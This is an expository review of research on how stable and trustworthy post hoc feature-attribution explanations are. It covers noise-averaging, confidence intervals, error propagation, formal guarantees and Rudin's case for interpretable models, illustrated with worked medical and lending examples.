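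However, the condition on the output is looser than it sounds. Kiourti and colleagues chose a large δ, using 5 for the generated images they show. If the other logits stay the same, a change of 5 alters the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 148. As printed, the training objective favours images whose logit has fallen by at least δ, although the researchers report that the generated images stay within δ. Even if the outputs had to be identical, the model could still base them on different evidence.

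Kiourti and colleagues also found that robust methods were not always faithful. They measured fidelity by removing groups of features and checking whether the output changed as the attributions predicted. SmoothGrad ranked second for robustness but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated Gradients was less robust but more faithful. The fidelity test may put SmoothGrad at a disadvantage, since gradients describe the effects of small changes rather than of removing whole features.

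Random noise can also make an explanation method look worse than it is by producing unrealistic inputs. When Kiourti and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to an image's pixel values, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%, although the copies were still numerically close to the original. The explanation of a misclassified copy should differ from the explanation of the original because the network made a different decision.

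Even when the label stays the same, the model may behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data. For example, a round tumour with a radius of 10 mm has a cross-section 62.8 mm in perimeter and 314 mm² in area. No outline of that length can enclose a larger area, so a test that raises the recorded area by 5% without changing the perimeter describes an impossible shape. Nothing in training would have made the model handle such a shape sensibly, and an explanation method that faithfully reports the erratic response will get a poor stability score.

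Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, therefore generate test inputs that resemble the observed data. They also say that a stability score should ideally be higher for realistic neighbours than for unrealistic ones. Because they set this requirement in advance, a higher score on realistic inputs does not by itself show that their test is more accurate. Tests also should not exclude every impossible combination. A scanner that measures perimeter and area with separate errors can record impossible shapes, and a test for that scanner should include them.

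### One network, two heatmap methods

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, tested two explanation methods on three image networks. They took networks trained on everyday photographs and retrained them to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They trained only the final layer for the first 10 passes through the training data, then the whole network for the next 10. They compared heatmaps from passes 8 and 19, using only the 2,430 test images (out of 3,354) that all three networks classified correctly both times.

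Both explanation methods are variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each cell of a feature map by that cell's gradient, while Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order derivatives to calculate one weight for the whole map. The stability score was the area highlighted in both heatmaps divided by the area highlighted in at least one, so identical highlights score 1.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
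| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3's explanations look most stable under LayerCAM and DenseNet201's under Grad-CAM++, while ResNet50V2's rank last under both. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the explanation method.

The way the scores are averaged exaggerates the reversal. The averages give rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis accounts for more than half of each score's weight despite making up only 4% of the test images. Without this weighting, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019. Within classes, the ranking of the two leading networks reverses only for pneumonia. The choice of method still matters a great deal for some diseases. On COVID-19 images, InceptionV3 scored 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

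Elangovan and Ting measured how much the heatmaps changed between two phases of training. They did not add noise to the images, so their figures do not measure how stable the heatmaps would be on a grainy scan. The networks also changed between the phases, and some of the change in the heatmaps may correctly reflect that. But they applied both methods to the same networks and images, so the difference between the methods' scores must come from how they compute the heatmaps.

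### Correlated features and retrained models

An explanation can also change when a hospital retrains its model, even if the patient's readings stay the same. Suppose a patient wears an oximeter on each hand and the two devices always agree. A model that gives the left device a weight of −0.2 and the right one a weight of 0 makes the same predictions as a model with those weights swapped. The SHAP formula from the linear example gives all the credit for oxygen to the left device in the first model and to the right device in the second, and each explanation is faithful to its model.

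Features in real data rarely carry identical information, but a tumour's radius, perimeter and area come close. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how a model can come to rely mostly on one of them. Gradient boosting builds a series of decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. If the first tree uses perimeter, it removes part of the information that perimeter and area share. Perimeter then has a slight advantage in fitting the remaining errors, so later trees tend to choose it again. A different random seed can give area the early advantage instead, with little effect on accuracy.

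In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking can avoid this problem entirely. Their theorem concerns rankings of features by overall importance in a model, such as the average size of their SHAP values, and it uses three definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is higher.
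- It is stable if it is the same for every model in the class under study.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in the same correlated group, the first is more important in at least one model in the class and the second is more important in at least one other. If this holds, no ranking of the features can be stable, complete and faithful to every model all at once.

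The proof is short. A complete ranking must put either perimeter or area first. Suppose it puts perimeter first. If the ranking is stable, it does so for every model. But some model gives more importance to area, and a ranking faithful to that model must put area first, which is a contradiction.

"Complete" here is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients. "Stable" refers to retrained models, so the theorem does not directly apply to noisy inputs. Once two models disagree about the order of a pair, no single ordering can match both, so the theorem depends mainly on the assumption that such disagreements occur. Correlation makes them likely among models of similar accuracy.

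If training treats two features symmetrically, two retrained models will rank them in opposite orders half the time. Caraker and colleagues observed nearly that rate, 48%, for one pair of features in a breast cancer dataset, but an average of only 18.7% within correlated groups in synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

One option is to give up completeness and report interchangeable features as tied. Averaging importance over many independently trained models gives these features nearly equal scores, but the average describes the whole group of models, not necessarily the one that a hospital or bank uses. Caraker and colleagues give an example from lending, in which a model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. After retraining, the main reason given to a rejected applicant could switch from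 one to the other, although the applicant's finances are the same.

### What a clinician can conclude

A developer can sometimes check whether a changed explanation is correct. In the modified risk score, lowering lactate from 4.2 to 4.0 leaves the score at 1.2 when the oximeter reads 90 but lowers it from 1.1 to 1.0 when the oximeter reads 91. The model therefore responds to different readings in the two cases. To make such changes rarer in tests of explanation methods, Ju and colleagues suggest using models trained to resist attacks and leaving out low-confidence predictions. That would make comparisons between methods fairer, but it would not help a doctor whose patient has a low-confidence prediction.

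Defenders of stability can therefore accept that a changed explanation may be correct and still object to relying on it. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) describe a clinician who uses a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. Two pathology images look identical and the model labels both malignant, but the heatmaps highlight different places. The model may really use different tissue in each image, in which case its evidence depends on details too small for the clinician to see, and a developer would try to improve the model. Or the explanation method may have produced the difference, in which case at least one heatmap misrepresents the model, and the developer would change the method. The clinician cannot tell from the heatmaps which problem it is, but either one is a good reason not to choose the biopsy site from a heatmap alone.

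## The view that explanation error can be estimated, reduced and bounded

Some researchers estimate how large an explanation's error is, then try to reduce it or prove a limit on it. They want to treat explanations like a thermometer that is accurate to within half a degree, which is still useful because its users know how far to trust it. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024), from the UK's national measurement institute, states the principle behind this view, that a measurement reported without its uncertainty is incomplete. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) apply the principle to explanations in *Is your explanation stable?* and want every attribution to come with a confidence interval. A doctor told that low oxygen contributed 1.2 to a risk score would then also be told that the figure could easily be off by 0.4.

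### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method by Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to the input many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

smoothed map(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + εₖ), for k = 1 to n

Here M is the ordinary gradient map, n is the number of copies, and each εₖ is a new draw of normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The usual settings are 50 copies and a noise level of 10%.

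In the risk score that uses whichever reading is more worrying, the gradient for the patient with a lactate of 4.2 switched from oxygen to lactate as the oximeter reading rose past 90.5. If SmoothGrad adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to the oxygen reading, about 60% of the noisy copies fall below 90.5 when the reading is 90, and about 40% when it is 91, so averaging their gradients makes the shift from oxygen to lactate gradual.

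| Method | Lactate, reading 90 | Oxygen, reading 90 | Lactate, reading 91 | Oxygen, reading 91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.30 | −0.08 |

The sudden switch becomes gradual, but the map no longer describes the model at the recorded reading. At a reading of 90, a small change in lactate would not change the score, yet SmoothGrad gives lactate 0.20. The map now describes the model's average response over nearby readings, which may be more useful to a doctor who knows that the readings fluctuate.

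SmoothGrad does not remove the error already in the reading. If the true value is t and the oximeter's error is e, the recorded value is t + e and a noisy copy is t + e + ε. Averaging over copies removes ε, which the program added, but leaves e. Suppose the true saturation is 90 and the oximeter records 92. In the linear risk score, the SHAP contribution of oxygen is then −0.2 × (92 − 96) = 0.8 instead of 1.2, and the average over a million copies centred on 92 is still 0.8. Averaging repeated real measurements helps because each has its own error. With four independent readings, the standard deviation of the oxygen contribution falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

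The added noise can also create new errors. If a patient's saturation is 99% and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, about 31% of the copies have an impossible saturation above 100%. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad's maps to such out-of-range copies. It expresses this part as the probability of drawing a value outside the valid range, which it finds can be as high as 12.62% for images.

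### Confidence intervals from the median

When each explanation takes long to compute, an average may have to rely on only a few of them. One extreme value can then distort the average, and the usual formula for its confidence interval is reliable only for large samples. Gan and colleagues therefore use the median in their method, MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution). MeTFA also explains many noisy copies of the input, but then only counts how many of a feature's scores exceed a chosen threshold.

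Counting works because any score has an even chance of falling above the median, whatever the shape of the distribution. If a feature's median score were equal to the threshold, the number of scores above the threshold would be distributed like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. With 10 copies, the chance of 9 or more scores above the threshold would be 11/1024, or about 1%, and the chance of 8 or more would be 5.5%. At the usual 5% level, MeTFA therefore classifies a feature as important if at least 9 of its 10 scores exceed the threshold, unimportant if at most 1 does, and undecided otherwise. The test needs at least five copies, but Gan and colleagues use 10 because five leave too many features undecided.

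In the linear risk score, the test could compare oxygen's contribution with lactate's, which is 0.5. If the oximeter reads 90 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, oxygen's contribution is above 0.5 in about 96% of the copies, and the test labels oxygen important about 94% of the time. If the oximeter reads 93, oxygen's contribution is above 0.5 in only 60% of the copies, and the result is nearly always "undecided", a useful warning that it is uncertain which of the two contributes more.

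The same coin-toss argument gives a confidence interval for the median. With 10 copies, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest score contains the median about 98% of the time. The formula as printed starts one place too low, at the lowest score, so the interval is lopsided but still valid. MeTFA also produces a smoothed map by averaging only the scores inside the interval, so extreme values have no influence.

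Gan and colleagues tested the smoothed maps on 100 photographs using RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and scores each pixel by the average prediction when that pixel is visible. They measured how much the scores varied under three kinds of noise. MeTFA reduced the standard deviation by 44% to 66%, even when it assumed a different kind of noise from the one in the test. Faithfulness on the original images changed only slightly. Part of the reduction in variation may come from averaging away RISE's own randomness. One kind of noise changed the brightness of each pixel separately, so it did not resemble a scanner that makes the whole image too bright.

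MeTFA's interval covers the median explanation of noisy copies of the recorded input, which can differ from the explanation that the patient's true values would give. In the earlier example, the oximeter records 92 when the true saturation is 90. With 10 copies, the interval for the oxygen contribution typically runs from about 0.4 to 1.2. With 100 copies, it narrows to about 0.7 to 0.9 and excludes the correct value of 1.2, even though the oximeter is no more accurate.

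### Propagating input error through the explanation

An error bar for the patient should reflect the sensor's noise and should not shrink merely because a computer did more work. Metrology has a standard formula for this, called first-order propagation. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, apply it to explanations:

Var(e) ≈ J Σ Jᵀ

- e is the explanation, a list of attributions.
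- Var(e) is its covariance matrix. The diagonal contains the variance of each attribution, and the other entries show how the attributions vary together.
- J is a table of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the change in attribution i per unit change in input j.
- Σ is the covariance matrix of the input errors, which is the noise model.
- Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.

The formula treats the explanation as a linear function of the input near the recorded values. This is exact for the SHAP values of the linear risk score, where J has 0.5 and −0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If only the oximeter is noisy, with a standard deviation of 2, the only nonzero entry of Σ is 4. The variance of the oxygen contribution is then (−0.2)² × 4 = 0.16, so its standard deviation is 0.4, as before. The off-diagonal entries of Σ account for correlated errors, such as those of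 two sensors that both react to a patient's movement.

Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether the formula holds for neural networks. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and another to predict the fuel consumption of cars from nine features. They added normally distributed noise to the inputs, with standard deviations from 0.000001 to 0.5, and compared the actual variance of the explanations with the variance the formula predicted. The results, averaged over 10 inputs from each dataset, fell into three groups.

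| Explanation method | Data | As the noise shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Digits and cars | Variance shrank in proportion, as predicted |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Cars | Variance shrank in proportion, as predicted |
| Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation | Cars | Both the variance and the prediction were zero for small noise |
| All four gradient-based methods | Digits | Variance stopped shrinking, contrary to the prediction |

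The network consists of ReLU units, so its gradient stays constant until the noise is large enough to switch a unit on or off. The zero variance for cars therefore does not mean the explanations were especially good.

The plateau for digits is more serious, because even a far more precise sensor would not make the explanation more precise. When Chiaburu and colleagues removed the ReLU units from the digit network, the plateau disappeared. The risk score that uses the more worrying reading shows how a plateau can arise. If the oximeter reads exactly 90.5, even tiny noise puts the gradient on lactate half the time and on oxygen the other half, so the oxygen gradient has a standard deviation of 0.1. At a reading of 90, noise of 0.1 points almost never moves the reading as far as the switching point at 90.5. A plateau that persists down to noise of one millionth therefore suggests that the digits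 lie almost exactly on such switching points, perhaps because so many of their background pixels have the same value.

The formula can also underestimate the variance. At a reading of 90, the derivative of the gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no variance. But if the oximeter's noise is 2 points, the gradient switches, and the true standard deviation is again about 0.1. Chiaburu and colleagues suggest comparing the formula with a simulation. If the two agree, a user can report the error bar with some confidence. If they differ widely, the explanation method may be unreliable at that noise level. Chiaburu and colleagues concede that real noise can be skewed, have frequent extreme values, or depend on the size of the reading, and their experiments cover none of these cases.

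Another approach widens the error bar on an explanation where the model's behaviour is complicated. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2024) uses the hypothetical example of two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium intake who receive the same diagnosis. The boundary between the model's two diagnoses winds between them, so the gradient gives a different main factor for each patient.

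GPEC estimates how well the explanations of known cases predict the explanation of a new one. It treats two cases as less similar the more the decision boundary near them winds. It measures this by the distance between points along the boundary, which bends make longer. If no similar case is available, the error bar is wide. GPEC then adds the variation from random sampling in methods such as LIME, which it can estimate by explaining the same input several times. Both parts describe the model and the explanation method but not the oximeter's error, so a complete error bar would also need first-order propagation or a simulation.

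### Guarantees and what they cost

An estimate of typical error can miss a rare large one, so some researchers prefer to prove a limit. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) do this for methods such as occlusion and SHAP in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. They assume that the model has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that moving the input by some distance changes the prediction by at most L times that distance. If a method replaces removed features with fixed values or with random values from the dataset, the same limit applies to predictions from the remaining features.

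A limit on the attributions follows. A Shapley value averages differences between two predictions, and each prediction changes by at most L times the change in the input, so the value changes by at most 2L times that amount. For d features taken together, this gives

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d × L × ‖x − x′‖

The guarantee covers every change of a given size, whether it comes from noise, bias or an attack, but it can be very loose. In the linear risk score, L is √(0.5² + 0.2²), or about 0.54. The limit for a 3-point oximeter error is therefore about 4.6, but the attributions change by only 0.6. For deep networks, L is usually too hard to compute exactly.

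For versions of SHAP that estimate removed features from the remaining ones, such as lactate from oxygen, the constant grows from L to L + 2BM. B is the largest possible prediction, and M measures how quickly the likely values of the removed features change with the observed ones. For two standardised, normally distributed features, Lin and colleagues' formula gives M = 0 if they are independent, about 0.6 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 5 at a correlation of 0.99. Realistic replacement values can therefore make the guarantee much weaker when features are closely related.

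Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, prove a different kind of stability. Their explanations select the most important parts of an image, such as the top quarter. An explanation is stable if the model still gives the same label when more of the image becomes visible. In one of their examples, the selected quarter of a photograph is enough for a network to recognise a goldfish, but revealing one more patch changes the label to axolotl, a kind of salamander.

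Their method, multiplicative smoothing or MuS, hides random parts of the image many times, keeping each patch with probability λ, and averages the model's predictions. A newly added patch is visible in only a share λ of these masked images, so it can change the average probability of any class by at most λ. In the worst case, the leading class loses λ and the runner-up gains λ. The label is therefore guaranteed to survive the addition of up to

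r = (p₁ − p₂) / 2λ

patches, where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities of the two leading classes. If p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.1 and λ is 1/4, then r is 1.4 and the guarantee covers one added patch. A similar formula covers removing unselected patches from the full image. Since p₁ − p₂ cannot exceed 1, no guarantee is possible unless λ is 1/2 or less, and even λ = 1/8 can cover at most 4 of the 64 patches that Xue and colleagues used.

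The guarantee comes with lower accuracy. With λ = 1/8 the model receives only an eighth of the image at a time, and accuracy falls as λ falls. Accuracy dropped especially sharply for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and less for transformers, a newer type of network that handles missing patches better. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, so a hospital would have to use that model for its predictions. It does not cover changes in pixel values, so a grainy scan could change both the prediction and the selected patches. An explanation that selects the entire image is also always stable in this sense.

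Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid the loss of accuracy by accepting a weaker guarantee. They estimate the stability rate, the share of all ways of adding up to r features that leave the label unchanged. Their algorithm adds random sets of features, runs the original model on each result and counts how often the label stays the same. To be within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, it needs

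N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, that is 738 runs of the model, however many features the image has. If the only goal is to show that exceptions are rare, 59 runs are enough. If the label survives all 59, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the possible additions change it. Someone searching deliberately could still find one that does.

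With this algorithm, Jin and colleagues could certify much larger changes than MuS can. On images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and all did better than a random selection. The methods were harder to distinguish on short social media posts. Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 1/2, often raised the stability rate while largely preserving accuracy.

The sample-size formula applies to any yes-or-no question, so it would also work for sensor noise. A hospital could explain the model's predictions for 738 noisy copies of a patient's record and report how often low oxygen remains the main reason. For the patient whose oximeter reads 93, that share would be close to 60%, but like MeTFA's interval, it would depend on the recorded value and the assumed noise.

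### Errors that explanation methods introduce

Explanation methods can introduce errors even when every measurement is correct. Removal-based methods run the model on inputs with parts blanked out, which may be unlike its training data. Researchers call the resulting distortion missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, demonstrate this bias in a network that finds tumours in brain scans. The network correctly reported a tumour on a full scan but switched to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant regions, although the tumour was still visible. The errors were systematic, since blanking generally pushed predictions towards "healthy". An explanation based on such predictions could credit regions that contain no evidence of a tumour.

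Earlier remedies fill the gaps with realistic content, retrain the model on blanked images or change its architecture. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model as it is and correct its output with a linear formula:

corrected scores = W × scores + b

For a model with m classes, W and b contain m² + m numbers, or six for a model with two classes. Training chooses these numbers so that the corrected prediction for a blanked input matches the original prediction for the complete input. Standard training cannot get stuck on a worse solution, so it finds the best possible linear correction. Because the distortion depends on how much is missing, the researchers recommend fitting a separate correction for each level of blanking. For images, they used 16 levels, from no patches blanked to 15/16 of them.

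The correction, called MCal, consistently reduced missingness bias on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables, and often matched or outperformed retraining. With the correction, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest on the brain scans were also better at preserving the prediction on their own.

One reason for caution is that the explanations describe the corrected model instead of the one that made the diagnosis. Another is that the correction is trained to reproduce the original prediction even when the blanked region contains the tumour, so it can learn to predict a tumour without visible evidence. A linear formula with six numbers can do this only crudely, but less missingness bias still does not guarantee a more faithful explanation.

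Integrated Gradients can also add noise of its own through what Myana and colleagues call weight variation, the shifting of credit among pixels when the gradients change. Their entropy-regularized version limits it by dividing the credit at each step with the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i. A small τ gives nearly all the credit to the pixels with the largest gradients, and a large τ spreads it almost evenly. The researchers prove a limit on how much credit a small change in the input can move between pixels, and doubling τ roughly halves that limit.

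At the typical setting of τ = 3, the method had a 47-fold average advantage in stability, and its maps matched the outlines of objects about 24% better than those of the next-best method. It also needs no noisy copies, so a picture takes 200 steps, whereas averaging such a method over 50 copies would take 10,000. In the same experiments, SmoothGrad itself had the lowest score on all six networks in a test that reveals pixels in order of importance and records how quickly the model's confidence rises.

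The formula does not use each input's distance from its baseline, which can make an explanation more stable by spreading an error across features. For the patient with a lactate of 3 and a saturation of 90, the linear risk score is 1.7 above average. With τ = 3, the formula attributes 0.88 to lactate and 0.82 to oxygen, although the correct contributions are 0.5 and 1.2. If the oximeter reads 93, the attributions fall to 0.57 and 0.53. Together they change by about 0.42 instead of 0.6, but the oximeter's error now also affects the attribution for lactate, which the laboratory measured correctly. Myana and colleagues designed the method for images, where all pixels use the same scale, so a model with two features in different units is an unusually hard case for it.

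### Why a shared offset remains

None of these tools removes an error that all readings share. Adding a constant to every reading leaves its variance unchanged, so JΣJᵀ is the same for the linear risk score whether the oximeter is accurate or reads 3 points too high. Noisy copies are centred on the wrong value. Even repeated real measurements, which do reduce noise, only make the wrong answer more precise. For a true saturation of 90, the 95% intervals for the oxygen contribution would typically be:

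| Independent readings averaged | Accurate oximeter | Oximeter reads 3 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 to 1.98 | −0.18 to 1.38 |
| 4 | 0.81 to 1.59 | 0.21 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.12 to 1.28 | 0.52 to 0.68 |

The correct contribution is 1.2. With the biased oximeter, the interval from a single reading is wide enough to include 1.2, but the intervals from 4 and 100 readings exclude it because averaging narrows the interval around the wrong value.

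An offset of known size is easy to correct. Here one would subtract 3 from the reading, or add 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to the contribution. But finding the offset requires a reference value that does not depend on the faulty device. MCal can use the complete image as its reference. Adel and colleagues describe another for thermocouples, temperature sensors whose readings drift after exposure to high heat. Their laboratory built a thermocouple containing a small piece of metal with a known melting point. When the metal melts, any difference between the sensor's reading and that melting point is drift. A fingertip oximeter has no built-in reference, so a hospital has to compare its readings with arterial blood samples to find the offset.

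## The view that high-stakes decisions should not rest on post hoc explanations

Some critics think that post hoc explanations should play no part in decisions about bail, loans or treatment, even if they come with error bars. They disagree about the alternative. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants organisations to replace black boxes with models people can read directly. Others, mostly writing about medicine, would keep the black box but test it as thoroughly as a new drug.

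### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes, "Explanations must be wrong." An explanation that reproduced everything a black box computes would be a readable model with the same predictions, and nobody would need the black box. If people still need the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. If a simple model used as an explanation agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and users cannot tell which.

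Even if an explanation matched all of a model's predictions, it might not show how the model works, because two models can make the same predictions from different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, which predicts reoffending. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

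The argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest when the explanation is a simple model that approximates the whole black box. An attribution describes less of the model's behavior, and its description can be exactly right. For example, a gradient correctly describes how a network responds to tiny changes in one input, although nobody could rebuild the network from it. The argument therefore proves that explanations are incomplete, but not that they are false.

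An explanation can be correct but too incomplete to be useful. Rudin shows two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. Both may correctly mark where the network found its evidence, but a user can't tell from them how it used those pixels.

### Exact Shapley values can mislead

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) prove in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that Shapley values, even when computed exactly, can be larger for an irrelevant feature than for a relevant one.

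Their definition of relevance comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their recorded values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

The later journal version, *Explainability is Not a Game*, gives an example in which a college uses a model with three features to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban homes, 4 for arts students from non-urban homes, and 0 for everyone in humanities or sciences.

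The model predicts 1 for an honours student from an urban home who studies sciences. Honours status alone guarantees this prediction, so it is the only relevant feature. To calculate its Shapley value, we treat all 12 combinations of features as equally likely, which gives an average prediction of 17/12. We then reveal the features in each of the six possible orders.

| Features already known | Expected prediction | After revealing honours status | Change | Number of orders |
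|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 2 |
| Urban home | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1 |
| Sciences | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1 |
| Urban home and sciences | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 2 |

The changes for honours status add up to zero over the six orders, so its Shapley value is 0. The urban home gets 1/12 and the field of study gets −1/2. The three values correctly add up to −5/12, the difference between this prediction and the average. But honours status was the one feature that determined the prediction, and anyone who reads its 0 as "no influence" will dismiss it.

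An error in the data can change the attribution for no good reason. If a clerk records the science student as an arts student, the prediction is still 1, and honours status still guarantees it. But the Shapley value of honours status goes from 0 to about −1.63, from the smallest of the three in magnitude to the largest. The logical explanation stays the same, because an error in a feature outside a sufficient set cannot affect the prediction. This does not hold if the clerk records the honours status incorrectly.

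Part of the problem in this example is that the calculation treats the predicted classes as quantities. If we instead count a prediction of class 1 as 1 and any other prediction as 0, honours status gets 1/2 and the other features get 0. This change does not help when the model's output is already yes or no. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features, excluding the two that always give the same answer.

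| Problem | Share of functions with at least one case | Share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Some irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.9% | 0.16% |

The same researchers prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones however many features there are. But these percentages come from a count that weights every possible function equally, and a trained model is not a random function, so they do not show how often a hospital's model would have the problem.

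A defender of SHAP can reply that it measures how each feature moves the prediction away from the average, whereas the logical explanation identifies what guarantees the prediction. The guarantee is more useful to a doctor who wonders whether a faulty reading could have changed the result, though it is hard to compute for large models. SHAP is easier to defend for models that add up a separate effect for each feature, because it provably gives the right answer for them. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) points out that this is far from solving the general problem, and that people can read such models without SHAP.

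### How accurate readable models are

Rudin's alternative depends on readable models being accurate enough. For records with meaningful features, such as age or number of past offences, Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth. One example is a model for criminal records from Broward County, Florida, that predicts an arrest within two years if any of these conditions holds:

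- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

This model is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but readable models performed just as well.

Rudin is optimistic that accurate models can be readable because a limited dataset often allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, known as the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain a readable model. Caraker and colleagues based their impossibility theorem on the same variety of models, but Rudin welcomes it because experts can choose a model they understand. However, the set is not guaranteed to contain a readable model, and finding one can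 take a great deal of computation.

Readable models are harder to build for images and free text. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) object in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that requiring such models would essentially mean giving up deep learning, and with it accuracy in tasks such as image recognition and genetic analysis. Rudin's alternative is the prototype network, a deep network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, so the explanation is part of the calculation. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were based on.

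People can interpret only the last step of a prototype network. They can see that the network scored two throats as similar, but the earlier layers that produced the score are still opaque, so a grainy picture could change it without anyone being able to see why. Researchers are still scaling up interpretable language models for free text.

### What readability does about faulty inputs

A model with fewer inputs gives people fewer chances to make a mistake. If clerks enter each COMPAS factor wrongly 1% of the time and the errors are independent, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error. The Florida model needs only age, sex and number of prior offences, so only about 3% of its forms would contain an error. Its users can also easily see which errors matter. For a 30-year-old with three prior offences, recording a fourth by mistake changes the prediction to arrest, but recording the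 wrong sex doesn't affect the prediction.

Readable models can also expose bad data during development. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some of them from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, performance varied by at most 1% between algorithms. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance much more, partly because the team found and corrected problems in the dataset.

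Rudin's remedy, a readable model, removes the errors that an explanation method introduces, but it leaves measurement errors in place. The linear risk score for lactate and oxygen is readable by design, yet a biased oximeter still halved the contribution of oxygen. Noise can also push a reading across the cut-off in a rule, and biased training data can give a model wrong weights that look reasonable.

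### Validation instead of explanation

Babic and colleagues argue that regulators should not make explanations a condition for approving medical AI. Post hoc explanations are not necessarily the real reasons for a prediction, so they give doctors what the researchers call "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. They can also be unstable, and they can hinder an investigation after a mistake because investigators would be working from an imperfect approximation of the model.

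Babic and colleagues want regulators to evaluate how well a system works when its intended users operate it, using well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. Doctors already prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials behind them, because they trust the approval process. In 2021, however, the makers of most AI devices on the US market had only needed to show that their device was substantially equivalent to an existing one, usually without a clinical trial.

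Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). As Cinà, Röber and colleagues summarise it in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), their argument is that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour but cannot support an individual decision. Users often cannot tell whether the explanation for one patient makes sense, so they fall back on intuition. For example, a heatmap over part of a lung does not show what the network used in that region. Ghassemi and colleagues would instead rely on rigorous validation across many different populations.

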